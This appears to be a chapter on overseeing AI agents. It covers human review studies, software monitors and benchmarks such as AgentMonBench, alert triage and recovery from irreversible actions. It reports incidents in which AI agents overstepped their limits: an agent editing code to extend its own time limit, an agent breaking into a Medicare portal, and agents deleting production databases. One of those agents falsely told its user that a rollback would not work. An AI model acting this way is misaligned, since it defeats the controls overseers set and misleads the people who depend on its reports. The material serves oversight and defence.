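People can also run their own checks on an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well they do this. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

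Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so an operator's confidence is weak evidence that she has found the problem.

Most participants did check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

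| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in other ways. The most common failure, in 23 cases, was to do only generic checks that weren't relevant to the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five cases, people saw evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

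A check aimed at a specific possible fault can reveal an error that a generic check might miss. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. If a participant instead entered an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the faulty code would give a balance of $50 rather than $0. To think of this test, the participant would have to ask what could be wrong with refunds in particular.

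For Dana, the revealing check would be the search for payments, because a real test account should not have any.

Programming skill helped with this kind of checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. They were no more likely to do an extra check in the second half, but they more often recognised what their checks revealed.

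A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled its rate. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. If alertness does fade this quickly, operators are most likely to miss an error when the agent's last few tasks went well, which is the situation they meet most often.

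The researchers also looked for outward signs of careful checking. People who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good checking from poor. A company therefore could not tell from clicks and keystrokes alone whether someone had reviewed an agent's work properly.

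### How much involvement is worth its cost

In Dana's case, there is a good argument for taking part during the run. The mistake began when the agent decided that an email domain identified test accounts. If it had paused to tell her that, she could have judged one short statement before any customer lost an account. By the end of the run, that decision was one of many details behind the number 412, and the emails had gone out.

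But each pause is also an approval prompt, and the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. PISTA pauses only for changes and important decisions, so it might have stopped Dana's 22-call run two or three times. An hour-long run with several sub-agents could produce dozens of pauses. Participants used PISTA for only one short task each, so the study cannot show whether they would still have read the explanations on the twentieth pause of the day. A person who has to follow every step may also save little time by using an agent.

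Many organisations still keep people closely involved in agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone would miss this difference, which amounts to 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

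The most promising compromise is for the operator to help make the few decisions that determine what the agent will change, and to check the rest afterwards with tests designed to expose mistakes. Dana would confirm the rule for recognising test accounts, then search the results for payments. None of the studies described here tested this combination. It also requires a way to identify those few decisions without asking the operator about every decision, which is one reason developers use software monitors.

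The evidence also comes from a narrow range of people and tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited only employees of one kind of company, and Dissanayake and colleagues used short programming exercises. PISTA's participants were mostly graduate students. In nearly all of these studies, answers were either right or wrong and mistakes harmed nobody. Participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. It is unclear how much that would have helped Dana, who considered removing test accounts a routine job.

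### Time and authority to intervene

Better displays cannot help someone who has no time to read them. In interviews before their experiment, some people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they knowingly checked less when they were in a hurry. One described this as a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

Passi and Singh (2026) make this point about organisations as a whole in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the agent can and cannot do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. Companies often provide only a way to intervene, such as a pause button, which is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

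Controls can also be weaker than they look, because a limit works only if the agent cannot change it. The report describes an early test of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. The testers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh warn that a person who approves an agent's work without these conditions may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. If Dana had clicked "approve" on the delete command, her company could have pointed to her approval as the cause. But she would not have learned about the customers from the command, and she may have had a dozen other prompts to answer that morning.

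Passi and Singh recommend that companies assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find. Dana's company could count reviewing as part of her workload and let her delay a deletion without asking a manager. It could also have someone who knows the customer database check large deletions, since an expert in coding agents might not know who uses mailbox.example. Passi and Singh also want agent developers to share the responsibility by making agents' work easier to inspect and their limits easier to set.

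The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers run agents on set tasks and examine the results afterwards. It explains why oversight is difficult there but does not measure how much oversight would improve with more time or authority. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defect, so the difference is only weak evidence that more time helps. A company could learn more by planting the same errors in the work that two groups review and giving one group longer to review it.

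## Software monitors that choose what a person should look at

A monitor is software, often a language model, that reads an agent's activity and picks out the parts a person should check, so she does not have to approve every step or read the whole trace. In a case like Dana's, the monitor has to find those parts among actions that all succeeded and that her credential allowed.

### From events to an alert

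A typical monitor works in four steps:

| Step | In Dana's run |
|---|---|
| Collect events | Gather the messages, the 22 tool calls with their results, and the database's record of the deletions |
| Group them | Put everything that followed from Dana's request together, including the sub-agent's work |
| Judge them | Compare what the agents did with what Dana asked for |
| Alert a person | Send Dana a short claim and the log entries that support it |

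A useful alert might read:

> The agent treated every address at mailbox.example as a test account. It took this rule from a notes file and did not check whether customers use the domain. It is about to delete 412 accounts. The relevant steps are 4 and 5.

The monitor would have to run alongside the agent to send this in time, and hold the deletion until Dana answered. A monitor that checks only finished runs could still have alerted her to the 37 customers before one of them complained.

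### Rules, baselines and model judges

Monitors can judge activity in three main ways, and each would notice something different about Dana's run.

| Method | What might trigger an alert | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One command deletes more than 100 accounts | A harmful action that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Statistical baseline | Dana's login usually deletes three accounts a week, and today it deleted 412 | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
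| Language-model judge | The agent relied on a notes file and never checked who used the accounts | Evidence that it misreads or that the log does not contain |

The rule and the baseline in this table both respond to the size of the deletion, so they would raise the same alert if all 412 accounts had been test accounts. They would also miss a run that deleted only the 37 customer accounts, if that number was below the rule's limit and not unusual for the login. A better rule would flag the deletion of any account with a recent payment. It would have caught this mistake with almost no effort, but somebody would have had to foresee the mistake to write the rule.

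A language model can compare the agent's actions with the wording of the request, so it can detect a problem that nobody anticipated. But it is slower, costs more to run and makes mistakes of its own.

Companies can combine these methods by using simple rules to decide when a model should review an agent's work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a review starts after 10 tool calls or five minutes of work, among other triggers. Dana's run would have passed the tool-call limit, but the review takes place just before the agent reports its results, which would have been after the deletion.

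### Explaining an action before it surprises someone

The idea of showing people what is likely to surprise them is older than language-model agents. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an agent should explain an action in advance when a person would probably not expect it. The researchers, at SRI International, had seen their own software agents suddenly change course. They first assumed a fault, then found that the agents had good reasons.

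Predicting surprise would seem to require a detailed model of what each person expects. They avoided this by listing seven common situations in which people tend to be surprised:

| Trigger | Why the action is surprising |
|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The agent acted differently in similar situations before |
| Unusual situation | Rare conditions call for an action the person has not seen |
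| Knowledge gap | The agent has information that the person lacks |
| Preference violation | The action goes against a preference someone has set |
| Equivalent options | The agent picks a less obvious option that works equally well |
| Plan deviation | The agent departs from its plan |
| Indirect route | The agent does not seem to be heading towards its goal |

Software can detect the first two from how often actions and conditions appear in past logs, much as a statistical baseline does. A preference violation can be the breaking of a fixed rule, such as "never enter a no-fly zone".

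The knowledge gap fits Dana's case best. Dana may not have known about the notes file, so a message such as "I am using the test domain listed in the notes file" would have given her a chance to object. An agent could send such a message without suspecting that the file was wrong, as long as it recognised that it was relying on something she had not mentioned.

The evidence for the proposal is slight. Four people tried to follow a fictional team of firefighting drones, with and without these explanations, and all four found the explanations useful. Gervasio and colleagues did not measure how many surprises their triggers would detect or how many unnecessary messages the triggers would produce.

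### AgentMonBench

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test how well language models do the monitor's job in software engineering. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

In SpecGAP, the monitor looks for things the code does that its written description doesn't specify. SpecGAP creates these gaps by deleting four or five requirements from each detailed description of working software. For example, a description might not say how to score unanswered questions, and the rule in the code could reverse a ranking of models.

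In SilentSwap, the description is complete, but the code departs from it in five places. For example, the code might check whether answers have similar meanings when the description calls for an exact match. The software still runs and passes its existing tests.

FeedbackTrace uses 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions used in the studies of agents' self-reports. In each session, the user objected to a decision the agent had made. For example, an agent might plan to delete saved data while cleaning up, although the user wanted to keep it. The monitor receives the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision.

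Dana's case resembles both SpecGAP and FeedbackTrace, because she never specified how to recognise a test account and would have objected to the agent's choice.

### How the researchers checked the answers

For SilentSwap, the researchers could check the answers by running the code. The existing tests had to pass before and after each change. A new test, written for that change, had to pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. They then ran the new test with the other four changes in place, to confirm that only its own change made it fail.

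The other two parts depend more on human judgement. Language models drafted much of the answer key, and people reviewed it. The reviewers kept the meaning of 486 of the 500 draft explanations for SilentSwap, but for SpecGAP they adopted a model's account of where the code implemented a requirement in only 322 of 484 cases. They changed the supporting evidence in 36 of the 100 FeedbackTrace sessions. After a second, independent review, the two reviewers agreed on 92.4% of the answers for SpecGAP, 93.6% for SilentSwap and 93% for FeedbackTrace.

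FeedbackTrace can include only decisions that a user noticed and disliked. If Dana had never learned about the 37 customers, her session could not have been included. The researchers also kept only sessions in which they found a single decision worth raising, so real sessions may be harder to judge.

### Building and reading the behaviour graph

The evidence about a decision is scattered across a long trace. Dana's request might be on the first page, the notes file on the third and the delete command on the twentieth. Sun and colleagues propose an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which brings related parts of the trace together before the monitor reads them.

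An ordinary program builds the graph by fixed rules, without using a language model. For Dana's run, it would work roughly as follows.

1. It divides the trace into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps an identifier and its place in the trace.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each with a demand, the actions taken and the response. Here the demand is "remove test accounts created before March", the actions include reading the notes file and deleting the accounts, and the response is the agent's report.
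3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task, and links tasks that follow or explicitly refer to one another.
4. It labels the latest task "current" and the others "history", and gives the monitor the whole arrangement with the original text.

The monitor then names one decision, explains why it matters and what the user should confirm, and cites one or two pieces of evidence. This arrangement would put the words "test accounts" closer to the command that selected accounts by domain. But the graph's links, like the parent identifiers in an audit log, would not show that the notes file led to the rule, so the monitor would have to infer it.

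For code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if the score is missing, return zero". The program groups behaviours by function and links functions that call one another or pass data. It ranks the files by how closely they match the description, and the monitor chooses which to open. The program then adds the functions one link away from those that match the description and displays their source code with line numbers.

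### How the models scored

Four of the benchmark's nine measures show the main results. All of them run from 0 to 1.

- **Missing requirements found** (SpecGAP). A full match between a finding and a deleted requirement earns 1 point and a partial match 0.5. The score is F1, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to compare reports with logs, with these points in place of matches.
- **Changes located** (SilentSwap). This measures how closely the lines the monitor cites overlap with the altered lines, averaged over the five changes. A citation of the wrong file or function earns nothing.
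- **Decision identified** (FeedbackTrace). The monitor earns 1 if it describes the same decision as the answer key, 0.5 if it describes part of it and 0 otherwise.
- **Evidence hit** (FeedbackTrace). This is the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one piece of evidence from the answer key.

Suppose a description lacks five requirements and a monitor reports four findings, of which two match fully and one partly. The points total 2.5, so the score is 2 × 2.5 / (4 + 5) = 0.56.

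The table gives each score without the graph and then with it, for six of the eight models:

| Monitor | Missing requirements found | Changes located | Decision identified | Evidence hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
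| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

The graph helped most with finding the right place in the code, and all eight models improved at this. It helped less with understanding what the evidence meant. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra cited the right evidence in four more sessions but described the decision slightly less well, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found slightly fewer missing requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol got much better at locating the silent changes, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.598.

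Some of these differences are too small to mean much. An increase from 0.55 to 0.61 is six sessions out of 100, and the researchers give no margins of error for the main scores. Two language models graded the descriptions, and a model grader can be too lenient, as the SWE-chat study of self-reports found. The two graders agreed on whether the graph helped or hurt in 40 of 48 comparisons.

The scores are also not a ranking of the models. Six of the eight ran with reasoning turned off. The other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, ran with it set to low, which may partly explain why they did best on the first two measures. All eight might do better with more reasoning.

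Across three of the models, the average evidence hit rate without the graph fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest third. Using the graph raised the rate in the longest third by 0.108.

Sun and colleagues then examined why three of the monitors failed even with the graph. In every failed FeedbackTrace session, the monitor had the complete evidence but did not identify which decision mattered, so a better search would not have prevented the failure.

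### Trying the graph in a working agent

The researchers also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, the agent had to check that a program could reach an online service. All four checks passed, but only because the program had reused a stored response. The agent reported success when it ran without the graph, but with the graph it found and reported that the program had made no live request.

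The review also made a difference in the other four tasks, though a single pair of runs per task is weak evidence. The researchers write that without the review, the agent did not disclose the key issues, but their record of one task shows that it explained its choice afterward. The agent carried out the reviews itself, so they were not an independent check.

### How an agent's account affects a model overseer

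A monitor may read the agent's own description of its work along with the evidence. If that description says the agent verified everything, the monitor might rely on that claim and check less. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models acting as overseers, which had to accept or reject another model's answer.

Each of the 19 tasks was to recommend a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The overseer saw the recommendation and a set of customer reviews. Half the recommendations were correct. The other half broke one requirement, and the reviews always included one that revealed the error.

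The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation, giving some no account, some a four-step summary, and others a detailed walkthrough of each requirement. The fullest version added a claim to have double-checked the requirement that a wrong answer violated. The accounts came from templates, so they were not records of real work. In half the cases, a label on each review showed which restaurant it described.

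Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers were not fooled. They rejected at least 99% of the wrong answers at every level of detail. But three of the five rejected many more correct answers when the account was longer:

| Overseer | Correct answers rejected, no account | With the fullest account | With the fullest account and labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
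| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Chen and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, which separates how well an overseer distinguishes good work from bad (*d*′) from how ready it is to reject (*c*). If *H* is the share of wrong answers it rejects and *F* the share of correct answers it rejects, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

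where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A more negative *c* means a greater readiness to reject. With unlabelled reviews, the average *F* rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Over the same range, *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while *d*′ rose only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66. The overseers had become more suspicious without becoming much better at telling right from wrong.

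When reviews were unlabelled, overseers explained about 60% of their wrongful rejections by saying it was hard to tell which restaurant a review described. They no longer gave this reason when the reviews were labelled. The three overseers still rejected more correct answers as the account grew, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

An operator could not easily use Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence scores to filter out its mistaken rejections. The scores averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

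For 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, the average overseer would make 202 mistakes with no account and 300 with a detailed one. With the detailed account, the overseer would miss seven fewer errors but raise 105 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

The study suggests that a monitor for Dana's agent should receive log entries labelled with the accounts they concern, and perhaps should not receive the agent's description of how careful it was. It does not show that a monitor would have recognized that the words "verified the result" were misleading. The restaurant overseers always had a review that exposed the error, but nothing in Dana's trace shows that 37 of the accounts had recent payments.

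### False alarms when mistakes are rare

In some of these tests, about half the answers were wrong, and in others every session contained a decision worth raising. Most actions in everyday work are fine, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms there.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day and 10 of them need a person's attention. A monitor catches 80% of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest:

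- real problems flagged: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- false alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- total alerts: about 208.

Only 8 of the 208 alerts, or one in 26, are right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 18 alerts, of which about 10 would be false. People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study needed roughly four minutes to identify a wrong answer. At four minutes per alert, checking 208 alerts would take nearly 14 hours, and checking 18 would take just over one hour.

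If the company made the monitor strict enough to cut false alarms from 2% to 0.1%, it would catch fewer real problems. Catching 80% of them with 2% false alarms corresponds to a *d*′ of about 2.9, where *d*′ measures how well the monitor tells the two kinds of action apart. With the same *d*′ and 0.1% false alarms, the monitor would catch only about 42%, or 4 of the 10. To keep catching 8, it would need a higher *d*′.

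Measured false-alarm rates are far higher than either figure. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not:

| Monitor | Real problems flagged, without → with graph | False alarms, without → with graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

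GPT-5.6 Luna missed very little because it flagged almost everything. The graph reduced false alarms for all three models here, but on SilentSwap it raised Luna's false alarm rate from 52% to 58%.

If the company's 10,000 actions came from 500 sessions, and 5 of those contained a real problem, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag about 82 sessions, about 3 of which would contain a real problem. Luna would flag about 420. Ordinary sessions may be easier to clear than the ones in the test, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

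### Grouping and ranking alerts

A company can reduce the load by showing reviewers one item per session instead of one per action. This also makes a bad session less likely to escape notice. Suppose each of the 500 sessions has 20 actions, and the 10 actions that need attention are in five sessions, two in each. The monitor from the first example would flag at least one of the two actions in a bad session 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

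How much reading the monitor saves depends on how its false alarms are spread across sessions. If each harmless action has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session of 20 actions has a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰), so the operator still has to read about 164 harmless sessions. If the false alarms cluster, perhaps because the monitor misreads one script each time it runs, 200 of them at ten per session would affect only 20 sessions.

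The company can also rank the flagged sessions by how serious the consequences would be if the alert were right. It might start with sessions in which an agent deleted customer records, moved money or wrote to people outside the company. Suppose 30 of the flagged sessions fit that description, including four of the five with a real problem.

| What the operator reads | Items | Real problems included |
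|---|---|---|
| Every flagged action | 208 | 8 actions |
| Flagged sessions, scattered false alarms | 169 | 5 sessions |
| Flagged sessions, clustered false alarms | 25 | 5 sessions |
| The 30 most consequential of the 169 sessions | 30 | 4 sessions |

If she chose 30 of the 169 sessions at random, she would find about one real problem. But ranking does not make the monitor more accurate, and one bad session is still among the 139 she did not read.

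Within the top group, the company could rank alerts by the chance that each is right multiplied by the harm if it is. A 5% chance of wrongly deleting 400 accounts is an expected loss of 20 accounts, so it should come before a 60% chance of wrongly deleting one. Dana's run would rank high even if the monitor estimated only a small chance of harm.

Measuring the size of the harm from records, such as the number of deleted rows or sent emails, is safer than relying on a model's opinion. In FeedbackTrace, models drafted the labels that separate decisions an agent must disclose from those merely worth disclosing, and human reviewers changed 25 of the 100 labels.

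The person who receives a correct alert also has to understand it. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people sometimes saw evidence of a defect without recognising it. An alert that includes the doubtful assumption and a suggested check, such as a search for payments, would help more than one labelled only "unusual deletion".

### How long discovery can take

A 2026 case shows how much time can pass between an agent's action and its discovery. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike Dana's agent, it had no permission for what it did. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

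Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates, in Australian time, from emails and messages released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
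| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. A monitor that raised an alert during the run could have eliminated most of the 54 days before OpenAI found it. The alert would not by itself have shortened the next 29 days, when OpenAI had a record of the incident but had not told the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

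The email went to a public inbox for security reports, where it remained for almost 36 hours until a daily check. A company that runs monitors can avoid such delays by deciding beforehand who receives each type of alert, how quickly they must read it, and who tells the people affected.

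## Irreversible actions and recovery

An operator who discovers a mistake late may no longer be able to undo it. Early discovery doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. In April 2026, a small company noticed within minutes that an agent had deleted its main database, but waited about two days to get the data back.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described an incident at the company in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before they go live. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider,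 Railway.

The agent needed a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. With a single request, the agent deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, but the newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms and their bookings were missing from the system. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

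Railway recovered the data that weekend. Crane and Cooper both say this took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The 30 minutes doesn't include the time between Crane's first public alert and that contact.

Railway gave its account of the deletion in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. The agent used Railway's API, which lets other software send it commands, and an older part of the API deleted volumes immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy Railway used.

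Railway now holds volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours too, and delays deleting their backups. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the incident as the reason.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's website did not make this choice obvious. These limits determine which systems a token can reach, but Crane also wanted limits on which operations it can perform. The only permissions of this kind that Abdelwahab describes are for outside applications that a user connects to Railway.

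### Which facts come from records

| Claim | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked Railway to delete a volume | Crane and Railway | The text of the request, which both published |
| The API deleted volumes without a delay | Railway | Its knowledge of its own software |
| The task was in staging, and the token was for domains | Crane | His knowledge of his company's work |
| The agent assumed that only staging would be affected | The agent | Its answer when Crane asked why it had acted |

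The last claim comes from the agent's "confession", which opens with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and lists the safety rules the agent had broken. The agent wrote the confession after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The trace could confirm some of it, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. Crane also states as fact that the agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch, but doesn't say whether he took this from the trace or the confession.

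Press accounts differ on what task the agent was given. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes "infrastructure optimisation" and a misread command to "clean up unused resources", neither of which appears in Crane's post. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live systems. Crane says he had given it a task in staging, although it reached a live system.

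The reports also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, which matches Railway's statement. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months, and TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* attributes the recovery to the three-month-old backup. The Techzine and TechRepublic accounts match Crane's first post, from before Railway found the newer data, so they are probably out of date rather than evidence of a partial recovery.

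### An agent that was wrong about recovery

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Unlike the PocketOS agent, it had clear instructions not to change anything, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

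Crane quickly knew he needed a backup, but only Railway could reach the recent one. Lemkin, by contrast, could restore his data himself, but might have given up because of what the agent told him. He later said he should have challenged the agent's claims. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

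Recovery is sometimes only partial. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### What it takes to undo an action

An operator can undo some actions by restoring the earlier state. For others, she can only take a further action that makes up for the first, and for some, neither is possible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide this range into five classes, shown here with examples from Dana's case:

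| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Listing the accounts |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing the notes file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that gives an acceptable equivalent | Creating a new test account to replace a deleted one |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Asking an administrator to rebuild the customers' accounts from a backup |
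| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending the closure emails |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS's deletion failed the second condition, because the recent data existed but Crane could not restore it himself. Dana's fails the third, because customers have already learned that their accounts are closed.

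The emails are hard to classify because the agent never asked to send them. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in R4, but they classify a change that triggers a notification by how recoverable the change is. Under that convention, a company could give Dana's deletion a low class and overlook the 412 emails. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts notifications may choose a higher class.

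*Task-State Governance* (2026) is more lenient about messages and treats a follow-up cancellation as compensation for a mistaken notification. That works if the customer reads both emails on the same morning, but not if they have already moved to a competitor.

### Snapshots and the work that came later

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Dana's company takes a snapshot of its database at 02:00 every night, and the sub-agent deleted the accounts at 10:12. The 02:00 snapshot contains all the deleted accounts that existed when it was taken, so it probably includes the 37 customers' rows.

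Restoring the whole copy would bring those rows back, but it would also return everything else to 02:00. The company would lose every order from the eight hours before the deletion and any since. Dana should instead restore only the missing accounts:

1. She withdraws the agent's credential and turns off automatic emails, so that the restored accounts don't trigger new messages.
2. She loads the 02:00 copy into a separate database.
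3. She copies the deleted accounts into the live database, with any orders and payments that the deletion removed. If she isn't sure which accounts belong to customers, she can restore all 412 and sort them out later.
4. She looks for changes since 02:00. A customer may have changed her address at 09:00, or opened a new account after receiving the email.

If the audit log recorded each account's state just before the deletion, Dana can use it to fill in the changes between 02:00 and 10:12.

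Waghmare and Sufi tested the danger of full restoration on small text files. In some tests, another writer changed a different paragraph after an agent had edited the file, and restoring the snapshot erased that writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. If the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

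The same problem appeared in Git, which records successive versions of code. A command meant to undo the agent's commit (a saved version) instead removed one that another contributor had added later. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the starting state would have passed.

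These were controlled tests on local files and databases, with no simultaneous writes. A busy customer database would be harder to restore safely.

A snapshot is also useless if the same mistake destroys it. PocketOS kept its backups in the volume that the agent deleted. Keeping live copies in several places doesn't solve this, because a deletion can spread to all of them. When Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's systems in 2024, the fund's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The fund recovered because it had a backup with another company.

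### Delaying the effect

Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but doesn't erase it until a set period has passed. Until then, recovery is quick and doesn't disturb later work. If Dana's database had marked the 412 accounts as deleted, she could have restored the 37 by removing the mark.

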